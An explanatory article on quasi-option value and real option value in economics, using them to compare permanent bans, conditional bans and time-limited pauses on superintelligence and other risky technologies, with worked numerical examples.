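# The value of waiting in choosing between permanent technology bans and time-limited pauses

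## Bans, pauses and the choice between them

Governments sometimes have to decide how to handle a technology that could turn out very good or very bad, before anyone knows which. They can allow its release, letting people build or use it so widely that withdrawing it later becomes difficult or impossible. They can also ban it with no end date, or pause it until a set date and then decide again. Governments have faced this choice over chemical weapons and human cloning, and since 2023 much of the debate has concerned artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

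One reason to restrict a technology early is that a government can usually lift a restriction but often cannot recall a technology that has spread. If better information about the dangers is on its way, a restriction preserves the chance to act on that information. Economists call the expected gain from that chance quasi-option value, and it can be positive even for a decision-maker who expects the technology to do more good than harm. This doesn't settle whether the restriction should be a ban or a pause, and the everyday vocabulary makes that choice harder to discuss.

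### Kinds of restraint

Two 2026 bills from the US senator Bernie Sanders show how hard it can be to tell a ban from a pause. One would impose a national moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passes AI legislation that protects the public, as Gizmodo reported in *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. The other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and also, according to MeriTalk, pause advanced AI development until Congress establishes federal safety rules. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Neither the moratorium nor the pause has a fixed end date, and any later Congress could repeal the permanent ban like any other statute.

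Four kinds of restraint differ in three separate respects: how long the makers of a rule intend it to last, what happens if nobody acts, and what it takes to change the rule.

| Restraint | Intended length | If nobody acts | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing ban | No end date | It stays in force | Someone must repeal it |
| Irrevocable ban | For ever | It stays in force | Nothing can lift it, whatever people learn |
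| Time-limited pause | Until a set date | It lapses, or a review must take place | Someone must renew it to keep it |
| Conditional ban | Until the technology passes a stated test | It stays in force | Someone must show that the technology passes |

Under this scheme, Sanders's moratorium and pause are both conditional bans, but unusual ones, because the condition is an act of Congress rather than a finding about safety. In practice, they are therefore close to standing bans.

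Few real bans are irrevocable. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is about as permanent as international law gets. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it has unlimited duration, but any party may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and states what those events are. Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* that most international agreements contain exit procedures, and that the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has thirteen articles with rules for agreements that lack their own.

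Governments have fought over what happens to a time-limited treaty if nobody acts before its term ends. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970 with an initial period that ran to 1995. As that year approached, some developing countries asserted that the treaty would then expire automatically. In *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, Graham used the treaty's text and negotiating history to dispute this. The parties settled the matter in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely, which removed the set date for deciding whether to continue it.

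### Three proposals for AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which now has more than 31,000 signatories. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not extend to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

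This is a time-limited pause, but an incomplete one. "At least" makes six months a minimum, and the letter contains no procedure for deciding in the sixth month whether to continue. The signatories also write that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which is a condition without a date. The six months could easily end before that condition was met. If the protocols were still unfinished by then, a voluntary pause would simply have expired. When the six months ended in September 2023, the Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, it called for a prohibition that ends when conditions are met instead of on a set date.

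Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Article I of the draft treaty prohibits parties from developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Article XV makes the treaty's duration unlimited.

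The ban's details would be easier to change than its purpose. The treaty's technical staff could propose new training limits, and a majority of a fifteen-member Executive Council could adopt them. If inaction posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits for thirty days. A two-thirds vote of the Council could authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Changing the treaty's purpose would require an amendment, which would need the support of a third of the parties to be formally considered, and a single refusal could then block it. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the ban would continue even if they agreed on nothing.

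A state could withdraw from the Yudkowsky–Soares treaty on twelve months' notice, under a clause worded much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country that leaves the Convention is no longer bound by it, but a country leaving the Yudkowsky–Soares treaty would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face "protective actions" by the remaining parties, up to military strikes as a last resort, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. The treaty therefore comes close to an irrevocable ban for a single government, but for the parties together it is a standing ban, which they could end whenever they agreed to.

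Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban of unlimited duration, but as Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what is presumably a very long delay. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they write that the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people, does not look to them "fundamentally unsolvable". They think researchers with biologically enhanced intelligence might solve it, given years or decades, and consider this one of several paths worth funding. The preamble of their draft treaty also refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but the articles on revision and duration set no test for when conditions have changed enough. The annotations describe how earlier treaties of unlimited duration ended. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs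 and Trade gave way to the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposes a global halt that falls between the letter and the treaty. The halt would begin, where necessary, with an emergency response, followed by a short-term pause of months to years. The pause is mainly meant to give time to set up the monitoring and international agreements that a longer halt would need. After it would come a "long-term moratorium", which could last "years, decades, or centuries". The signatories of the 2023 letter had used "moratorium" for an enforced stop of six months or more.

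Barnett and Scher would allow narrow uses of AI during the moratorium, in biology and medicine for example, and would permit more as understanding improved. The halt could end once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. This is a conditional ban, but nobody has yet written the test for lifting it. They say that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching such confidence, and that what to do during the moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future", perhaps to an international project modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would similarly postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Deferring the plan is reasonable if people will know more later, but it carries a risk, because a conditional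 ban works much like a standing ban when there is no agreed test and no body with the authority to declare that the technology has passed it.

Barnett and Scher now ask for something more modest. Since there is too little political will for a halt, they want governments to build the technical and legal means of imposing one, which they call an Off Switch. They too are arguing for an option, in their case the option to stop.

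### Weighing release against restraint

Comparing these policies takes some elementary decision theory. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Bostrom's simplest model applies this to superintelligence by counting the years of life that people now alive can expect. Without superintelligence he puts the average at 40 more years. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability *x* that everyone dies at once, then launching beats never launching whenever

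(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. At a risk of 50 percent the expected figure is still 700 years.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss many people would count as the worst part of extinction. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would drop to one in three. The model also compares launching today only with never launching, so it doesn't assess launching later.

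Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit the later it arrives. At 3 percent a year, a benefit of 100 that comes in 50 years counts for about 23 today. Assuming a constant yearly risk of death, the same rate reduces the 40 years in Bostrom's figures to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, and the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the break-even risk is about 61 percent. A modest disagreement over the discount rate can therefore decide whether a gamble looks worth taking. Discounting can also favour launching sooner, because Bostrom finds that if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatience to reach it can make the best launch date earlier.

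Updating means revising a probability in light of evidence. Bayes' rule does this by shifting belief towards each hypothesis in proportion to how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. In another of Bostrom's models, the true risk of catastrophe is unknown but takes one of seven equally likely values between 1 and 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. The system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails 80 percent of the time. Without the gradual safety progress that Bostrom also includes, a single pass lowers the estimated risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent, and a single failure raises it to about 80 percent.

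A government that discounts at 1.5 percent, for example, has a break-even risk of 61 percent. If it had to choose today between release and a permanent ban, it would choose release, because it estimates the risk at only 50 percent. If it first saw the test fail, it would choose the ban. So although it now expects release to be worthwhile, it has good reason to wait for the result, provided that the losses from waiting are smaller than the losses from the mistakes it would avoid.

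The test result is useful only if the government can still act on it. Under an irrevocable ban, a pass would change nothing. Under a standing ban, it would matter only if someone then got the ban repealed, and a six-month pause might end before the test was finished. The argument for waiting may favour one of these policies over the others, or it may show only that release should not happen yet. The choice between a ban and a pause depends on which of these is true.

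## Quasi-option value and how it is calculated

Two papers about land showed how to calculate the value of being able to act on later information. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict them to some degree. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Henry called this result the irreversibility effect, and economists still use the term.

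Arrow and Fisher called their number quasi-option value. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) later combined the two papers' reasoning in a single framework.

### The two-period model

In the original problem, a planner decides whether to develop a tract of wild land. The same model fits a government deciding whether to release a technology. If the government releases the technology in period one, it remains in use in period two, whatever anyone learns. If the government waits, it can decide again at the start of period two. At the first decision, the government knows what release would bring in period one but not in period two, which it will find out before the second decision.

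"Waiting" here means any policy that prevents release in period one and leaves the choice open in period two. This includes a standing ban that the government can repeal and a pause that ends on time.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, state the further assumption that the information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. Their example is a wild species that might have medicinal uses, which researchers would discover by studying the species, not by developing its habitat.

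Let *r* be the gain from release in period one and *n* the gain from holding back in period one. Let *X* be the uncertain gain in period two if the technology is in use by then, and *Y* the gain if it isn't. E[ ] stands for an expected value and max{ } for the larger of two numbers. The government can then work out three values:

- Releasing now: *R* = *r* + E[*X*]
- Waiting without learning: *W* = *n* + max{E[*X*], E[*Y*]}
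- Waiting with learning: *L* = *n* + E[max{*X*, *Y*}]

*W* and *L* differ only in the order of two operations. Without learning, the government has to choose its period-two policy by comparing averages. With learning, it sees the actual outcome and picks the better policy for that outcome, so the averaging comes last. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

Quasi-option value = *L* − *W* = E[max{*X*, *Y*}] − max{E[*X*], E[*Y*]}

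The first-period gain from holding back, *n*, appears in both *L* and *W* and cancels out. The first-period gain from release, *r*, does not enter the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose releasing a technology in period one brings a gain of 10 in that period. In period two, it brings a further gain of 100 with probability 0.7 or a loss of 150 with probability 0.3. Holding the technology back brings 0 in either period. Releasing it in period two instead brings the same gain of 100 or loss of 150, so the government loses only the initial 10 by waiting.

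- Releasing now: 10 + (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 150) = 35
- Waiting without learning: the larger of 25 and 0, which is 25
- Waiting with learning: (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) = 70
- Quasi-option value: 70 − 25 = 45

A government that ignores the prospect of learning compares 35 with 25 and releases the technology. If it took learning into account, it would compare 35 with 70 and wait, even if its beliefs about the technology and how much it cared about the benefits stayed the same.

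The 45 also equals the probability of the bad outcome times the loss the government would avoid (0.3 × 150). Fisher and Hanemann (1985) derive this shortcut in *Quasi-Option Value* for cases with two outcomes in which release looks worthwhile on average. They also describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax, a notional charge on the irreversible choice. A ministry that could only work with averages could subtract 45 from the value of release, compare the resulting −10 with 25, and still reach the right decision.

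The value and the tax are equal only because the choice in the model is all-or-nothing. They can differ when a planner can develop part of the land, and Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling the charge a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from the value.

### Why it is never negative

For each possible outcome, the better policy is at least as good as both release and holding back. The average value of choosing the better policy each time must therefore be at least as high as the average value of always releasing and that of always holding back. So E[max{*X*, *Y*}] cannot be smaller than max{E[*X*], E[*Y*]}.

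This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards. With *Y* at 0, the graph of max{*X*, 0} is flat while *X* is negative and then slopes up, so the function is convex. In the example, the function of the average is max{25, 0}, or 25, and the average of the function is 70.

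The proof does not depend on attitudes to risk. The government in the example is risk-neutral, so it cares only about expected values, and its quasi-option value is still 45. A risk-averse government could measure *X* and *Y* in utility instead of money, as Fisher and Hanemann point out, and the same proof would apply.

Quasi-option value is zero when information would not change the decision. If the bad outcome were a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 150, for example, release would be the better policy in either case. Imperfect information lowers quasi-option value and can reduce it to zero. Suppose the government will have only a test result by period two, and the test classifies safe and dangerous technologies correctly 80 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 47, and quasi-option value falls from 45 to 22. If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, release would still look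 slightly worthwhile on average after a failed test. The government would release whatever the result, so quasi-option value would be zero and waiting would be worth 25, less than the 35 from releasing now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) sets out the general result that a more informative signal is never worth less than a less informative one.

### How it varies with the odds

The table below shows the values when only the probability of the good outcome changes. The last column gives real option value, a related measure from investment theory.

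| Probability of good outcome | Release now | Wait without learning | Wait with learning | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −65 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | −15 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 70% | 35 | 25 | 70 | 45 | 35 |
| 95% | 97.5 | 87.5 | 95 | 7.5 | 0 |

Quasi-option value peaks at 60 percent, where the period-two gain from release averages zero and the government is least sure which policy is right. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) explains this pattern with two options, a call (the right to buy at a fixed price) and a put (the right to sell at a fixed price). Quasi-option value equals whichever of the two is worth less. At 70 percent, the call, which is the right to release after good news, is worth 70, and the put, which is the right to back out after bad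 news, is worth 45, so quasi-option value is 45.

Quasi-option value therefore does not measure danger. A technology with a 30 percent chance of turning out well is far more dangerous than one with a 60 percent chance, but its quasi-option value is half as large. The case for restraint at 30 percent is that release would be a bad bet. Learning gives the government a chance to discover that the technology is safe. That chance is worth 30 only if the government could then allow the technology, which an irrevocable ban would rule out.

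### When release is still the better choice

The government should sometimes release the technology now even when quasi-option value is positive. If the first-period gain from release in the original example were 60 instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 85 and waiting with learning would still be worth 70, so the government should release. Quasi-option value would still be 45, because its formula does not include the first-period gain, *r*. The two choices are equally good when that gain is exactly 45. Whenever release has a positive expected value in period two, the government need only compare quasi-option value with what it would lose in period one by waiting.

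With the first-period gain back at 10, release also becomes the better choice once the probability of the good outcome exceeds about 93 percent.

The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, *L* − *R*. With a first-period gain of 60, the net benefit of waiting is −15, but quasi-option value remains 45. Fisher and Hanemann also quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

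Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the rule that a government should release now only if the net present value of release exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and "simple option value". Net present value here is the expected gain from releasing now compared with never releasing. Simple option value is the expected gain from still being able to release later, even if the government learns nothing by waiting, and in this example it is 25. If the first-period gain is 30, net present value is 55, but waiting with learning is worth 45 + 25 = 70, so waiting is better. Comparing net present value with the quasi-option value of 45 alone would wrongly favor release, because it leaves out the 25 the government could still expect to gain by releasing later.

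The 70 for waiting with learning already includes quasi-option value, so adding another 45 as a separate benefit would count it twice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues that describes this value as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". Someone who has already found the best policy by allowing for future learning does not need to calculate it.

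Quasi-option value also differs from the most the government should pay for the information. In the original example, a government that knew it would learn nothing would release at once and expect 35. If it could learn the truth by period two, it would wait and expect 70. It should therefore pay at most 35 for the research, not 45. Fisher and Hanemann call quasi-option value a *conditional* value of information because it assumes that the government holds back in period one whether or not it will learn the truth. They show that it is never less than the unconditional value. With a first-period gain of 60, the research would be worth nothing, since the government would release without waiting for the results.

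Fisher and Hanemann estimated how large the correction might be in a partly hypothetical case based on a perennial relative of maize found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat would yield any benefit from a new crop, up to $6.82 billion a year, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would be worthwhile, with benefits of up to $7 billion. On average, development was worth $3.111 billion in the second period and preservation $0.763 billion. Quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. Development should therefore go ahead immediately only if its first-period benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner using averages alone would develop if they were greater by any amount.

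Few estimates of quasi-option value exist for real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of a dangerous technology. In the worked example, raising the possible loss from 150 to 300 would make the expected value of release negative, even without counting the value of learning.

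### Real option value

Investment theorists developed a similar measure for companies. A firm that builds a factory usually can't get its money back if the market turns, so it may pay to delay even a project with a positive expected profit. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this approach widely known with their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their measure, real option value, is the gain from being allowed to postpone a decision, compared with having to decide now or never:

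Real option value = max{*R*, *L*} − max{*R*, *N*}

*N* is the value of never releasing, which is 0 in the worked example. The government can get 70 if it can wait and 35 if it must decide now or never. Real option value is the difference, 35.

Quasi-option value is 45 because it compares the value of waiting when the government learns with the value of waiting when it doesn't. The government forgoes the first-period gain of 10 in both cases, so the gain doesn't affect the result. Real option value compares waiting and learning with the best now-or-never choice, which in this example is immediate release, so it subtracts the 10 that the government loses by waiting. If the first-period gain rises to 30, real option value falls to 15 and quasi-option value stays at 45.

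In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for 200 this year, and next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected net value of 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about 773, so real option value is about 173. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* also calculates the factory's quasi-option value. If the firm had to wait but learned nothing, the project would be worth about 545, so quasi-option value is about 227. The difference of roughly 55 between the two option values is the cost of delay. The firm misses the first year's sale of 200 but saves about 145 by paying for the factory a year later.

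Real option value gives a simpler decision rule. If it is positive, the decision-maker should wait. If it is zero, the project should go ahead when its net present value is positive. The finance paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work, because it ignores current gains and needs a correction before it can guide a decision. Traeger agrees that real option value is probably the more straightforward rule, but prefers quasi-option value, together with simple option value, for showing the trade-offs involved. The separate figures are more useful for choosing between a ban and a pause, because a single net figure would not show whether the losses from delay or the information gained had changed. A longer restriction may increase the losses without producing any more information, while a better research programme may produce more information without increasing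 the losses.

### Are the two measures equivalent?

For a few years, quasi-option value and the option value used in investment theory appeared to be the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a working paper published in a journal in 2000, argued that they were formally equivalent. Equivalence would have let environmental economists use results from the much larger literature on investment.

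Fisher wrote the value of being free to wait as max{*R*, *L*} and the value without that freedom as max{*R*, *W*}. Fisher then subtracted the second from the first and cancelled *R*, leaving *L* − *W* as quasi-option value. But *R* cancels only if it exceeds neither *L* nor *W*. In the worked example, *R* is 35, *L* is 70 and *W* is 25, so the correct difference is max{35, 70} − max{35, 25} = 70 − 35 = 35, whereas cancelling *R* gives 70 − 25 = 45.

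Mensink and Requate (2003) made the correction in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, published in a journal in 2005. They split real option value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", *W* − *R*, which is what the government would gain or lose by waiting if it learned nothing. In the example, the pure postponement value is 25 − 35 = −10. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 45 gives a real option value of 35. Fisher conceded the point in a reply the same year.

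Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, read Fisher more charitably. They suggested that Fisher had tacitly assumed a planner who would hold back in period one even without expecting to learn anything. Under that assumption, the two measures coincide as long as waiting without learning is worth no more than never going ahead. In the example, they coincide when the good outcome has a probability of 30 or 50 percent. They diverge at 60 percent and above, where a government that ignored learning would release the technology. Those are also the cases in which the value of learning matters most, because nothing else could stop the release.

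Mensink and Requate's formula covers the situation in which release has a positive net present value but waiting is better still. Traeger, whose paper came out in a journal as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014), extended it to every case:

Real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value (if positive) + the advantage of releasing now over waiting (if there is one)

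In the original example, real option value is 45 + 25 − 35 + 0 = 35. If the first-period gain is 60, it is 45 + 25 − 85 + 15 = 0. Real option value can also exceed quasi-option value. Suppose early release causes a loss of 20 in period one, perhaps because of accidents while people are still learning to use the technology. Releasing now is then worth 5 on average, and real option value is 65, because waiting avoids the early accidents as well as providing information.

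Traeger describes quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has waited, and real option value as the net value of waiting, given that learning will take place. The OECD chapter cites Traeger's paper for this distinction, but then defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the larger of the values of developing now and preserving for ever. By that definition, the quasi-option value in the worked example would be 35, which is actually the real option value.

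### The older "option value"

Economists had already used the term "option value" for something else. Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964 for the amount, above the expected value of using a good, that people might pay to keep it available when they aren't sure they will want it. Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would be worth 40 to them. Their expected benefit is 20. If they would pay up to 22 now for guaranteed access, their option value in Weisbrod's sense is 2.

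Graham-Tomasi explains that later research showed this premium comes from risk aversion, so a risk-neutral visitor would pay exactly 20. The premium does not depend on learning anything before an irreversible decision, so it would exist even if the visitor had to decide today and could never revise the choice. Bishop (1982) argued that for a risk-averse person it may be positive, negative or zero.

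## When the prospect of learning does not favour restraint

In the worked example, a government that expected to learn the truth had more reason to wait than one that expected to learn nothing. Under certain conditions this is always true, a result known as Henry's irreversibility effect. When those conditions do not hold, expecting better information can justify releasing more of a technology now.

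### When release settles everything

The effect is easiest to prove when the government must release a technology completely or not at all, and can do nothing useful with new information after release. Better information then leaves the value of releasing now unchanged and can only raise the value of waiting. So if waiting is the better choice with poor information, it remains so with better information.

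Epstein (1980) proves this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* for any decision-maker who maximises expected utility, no matter how the payoffs in the two periods are related.

A more general rule for yes-or-no decisions comes from a model of pollution control by Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. Applied to release, it compares what the information would be worth after each choice:

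Correction in favour of waiting = value of information after waiting − value of information after release

If release leaves the government with no further decisions to make, the last term is zero and the correction cannot be negative. But if the government could still act on the information after release, the last term could be the larger of the two, and the prospect of learning would favour release.

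### Releasing part of a technology

Governments can often allow limited use, for example by licensing a few sites. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the amounts of use the government allows in periods one and two, as percentages of full use. Let *p* be the government's beliefs when it chooses *q*₂, and let *J*(*q*₁, *p*) be the highest total payoff it can then expect. The slope ∂*J*/∂*q*₁ is the value of allowing slightly more use in period one.

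Epstein's main theorem concerns how this slope varies with beliefs, assuming that *J* is smooth and concave in *q*₁ and that there is a single best choice:

- If ∂*J*/∂*q*₁ is concave in *p*, better information never raises the best *q*₁.
- If ∂*J*/∂*q*₁ is convex in *p*, better information never lowers the best *q*₁.
- If it is neither, better information can move the best *q*₁ in either direction.

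Before a test, the government knows that its later beliefs will on average equal its present ones. A better test spreads the possible later beliefs further apart. By Jensen's inequality, this spread lowers the average slope if the slope is concave in those beliefs, which makes extra use in period one less attractive. If the slope is convex, the spread raises the average and makes extra use more attractive.

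Epstein applies the theorem to a planner who can pave over any share of a region's farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. Here benefits are separable, which means that the first choice affects the second period only by limiting what the planner can do then. Under separability, the part of the slope that depends on beliefs is

min{0, E[marginal gain in period two from use at level *q*₁]}

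Extra use in period one does later harm only if the government will then want less use and can't go back. Its later effect is therefore the smaller of zero and an average. This makes the effect a concave function of beliefs, so better information calls for less paving, or at least no more. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, gives a short proof of the same result.

For example, suppose that allowing *q* percent of full use brings a gain of *q* − *q*²/200 in period one. In period two the gain is the same if the technology is harmless, but only *q* − *q*²/40 if it is harmful, and the two are equally likely. The government can't reduce use once it has allowed it. It should allow 50 percent in both periods if it will learn nothing, but only about 43 percent at first if it will find out before period two whether the technology is harmful.

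Learning has this effect only if the news could be either good or bad. Epstein shows that more detailed news makes no difference when all the messages it distinguishes would lead the planner to pave more, or all of them would make the planner wish for less paving.

When choices are graded, quasi-option value no longer equals the tax that would correct a planner's decision. According to Graham-Tomasi, this led Hanemann to conclude in 1983 that the concept was not well defined. In the example, the quasi-option value of allowing no use in period one is 13.3, while a tax of about 0.29 per percentage point would lead a government that ignores learning to choose 43 percent.

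### When early release adds to later harm

Separability fails if today's release changes tomorrow's payoffs directly. Suppose the technology is a chemical that stays in the environment, so that *q*₁ and *q*₂ are now the amounts released in the first and second periods. Each release brings a gain of *q* − *q*²/200. The chemical is either harmless or causes damage of (*q*₁ + *q*₂)²/200, with equal probability. Nobody can remove the chemical, so *q*₂ can't be negative.

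| | Release in period one | Release in period two | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learning, with the same first release | 50 | 100 if harmless, 25 if harmful | 59.4 |
| Learning, with the best first release | 60 | 100 if harmless, 20 if harmful | 60 |

Here, expecting to learn the truth justifies releasing more now, even though the release is completely irreversible. After bad news, the government would still want to release another 20, so its inability to remove the chemical makes no difference. It can make up for a larger first release by cutting the second.

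The calculation follows Epstein's condition. Let *D* be the expected harmfulness of the chemical, which is 0 if it is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. As long as the government still wants some release in period two, the later loss from releasing one more unit now is

(1 + *q*₁/100) × *D*/(1 + *D*)

Without learning, *D* is ½ and the fraction *D*/(1 + *D*) is ⅓. With learning, the fraction is either 0 or ½, so it averages ¼. Because the loss is a concave function of beliefs, the value of extra release is convex.

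The information is also worth more after a larger release, rising from 4.2 if the government has released nothing to 10.7 if it has released 60. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the irreversibility effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility, but in this example that value decreases with flexibility.

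Forcing the government to choose between 0 and 100 in period one would not restore the effect. Without learning, each choice is worth 33.3. With learning, releasing 100 is worth 50 and releasing nothing is worth 37.5. The result for all-or-nothing choices therefore requires both a yes-or-no decision in period one and no decision after release that information could improve.

Economists had this kind of accumulation in mind when they applied the irreversibility effect to greenhouse gases. Some had argued that countries should cut emissions more because they would later know more about the damage. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's two conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower emissions. In a working-paper version, they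 also adapted an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of learning justified cutting emissions less now.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain why irreversibility may matter less here than it seems. In these models, irreversibility means that emissions can't be negative. That constraint affects the decision only if a country might later want to remove gas from the air, not just emit less. Gollier and colleagues considered that unlikely, although they allowed for it in their own model.

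The constraint can still make the prospect of learning favour a smaller first release when very bad news is possible. In the chemical example, suppose the damage is 4 times the original figure with probability 0.9 and 24 times with probability 0.1. Without learning, the best first release is 7.7. With learning, it falls to 6.8, because after the worst news the government would want to remove some of the chemical but couldn't.

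Restraint can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied a society that might emit less today to avoid lasting environmental damage, or might invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting money on equipment it turns out not to need. The prospect of learning strengthens both of these opposing motives. Gollier and colleagues observe that if a society can't scale back its pollution controls later, learning can make early precaution a mistake.

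### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues asked what kind of preferences would make a society more cautious when it expects scientific progress. In their model, people consume a product that may prove toxic. The damage depends on how much they have consumed in total, counting only the fraction of the first period's consumption that remains toxic, and they bear it in period two. Let *v* be the utility of consumption in that period, net of the damage. The answer depends on two properties of *v*:

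- Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble.
- Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier.

If the risk is small, or has only two possible outcomes, better information calls for less consumption now, whatever the other details of the model, if and only if

*P* ≥ 2*A*

The prospect of learning favours restraint only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. This condition reflects two opposing effects. People who will know more later can expect to choose better and be better off, so they have less need to hold back now. Risk aversion determines how strong this effect is. But they will also respond to the news, consuming much more of the product if it looks safe and much less if it looks dangerous, which makes their future more variable. Prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now.

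The condition is easier to interpret when relative risk aversion is a constant, *γ*. Then *A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so *P* ≥ 2*A* means *γ* ≤ 1. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2. Expected learning justifies more caution if *γ* is below 1, makes no difference at 1, and justifies less caution above 1. Estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, so the evidence is not enough to determine which case applies.

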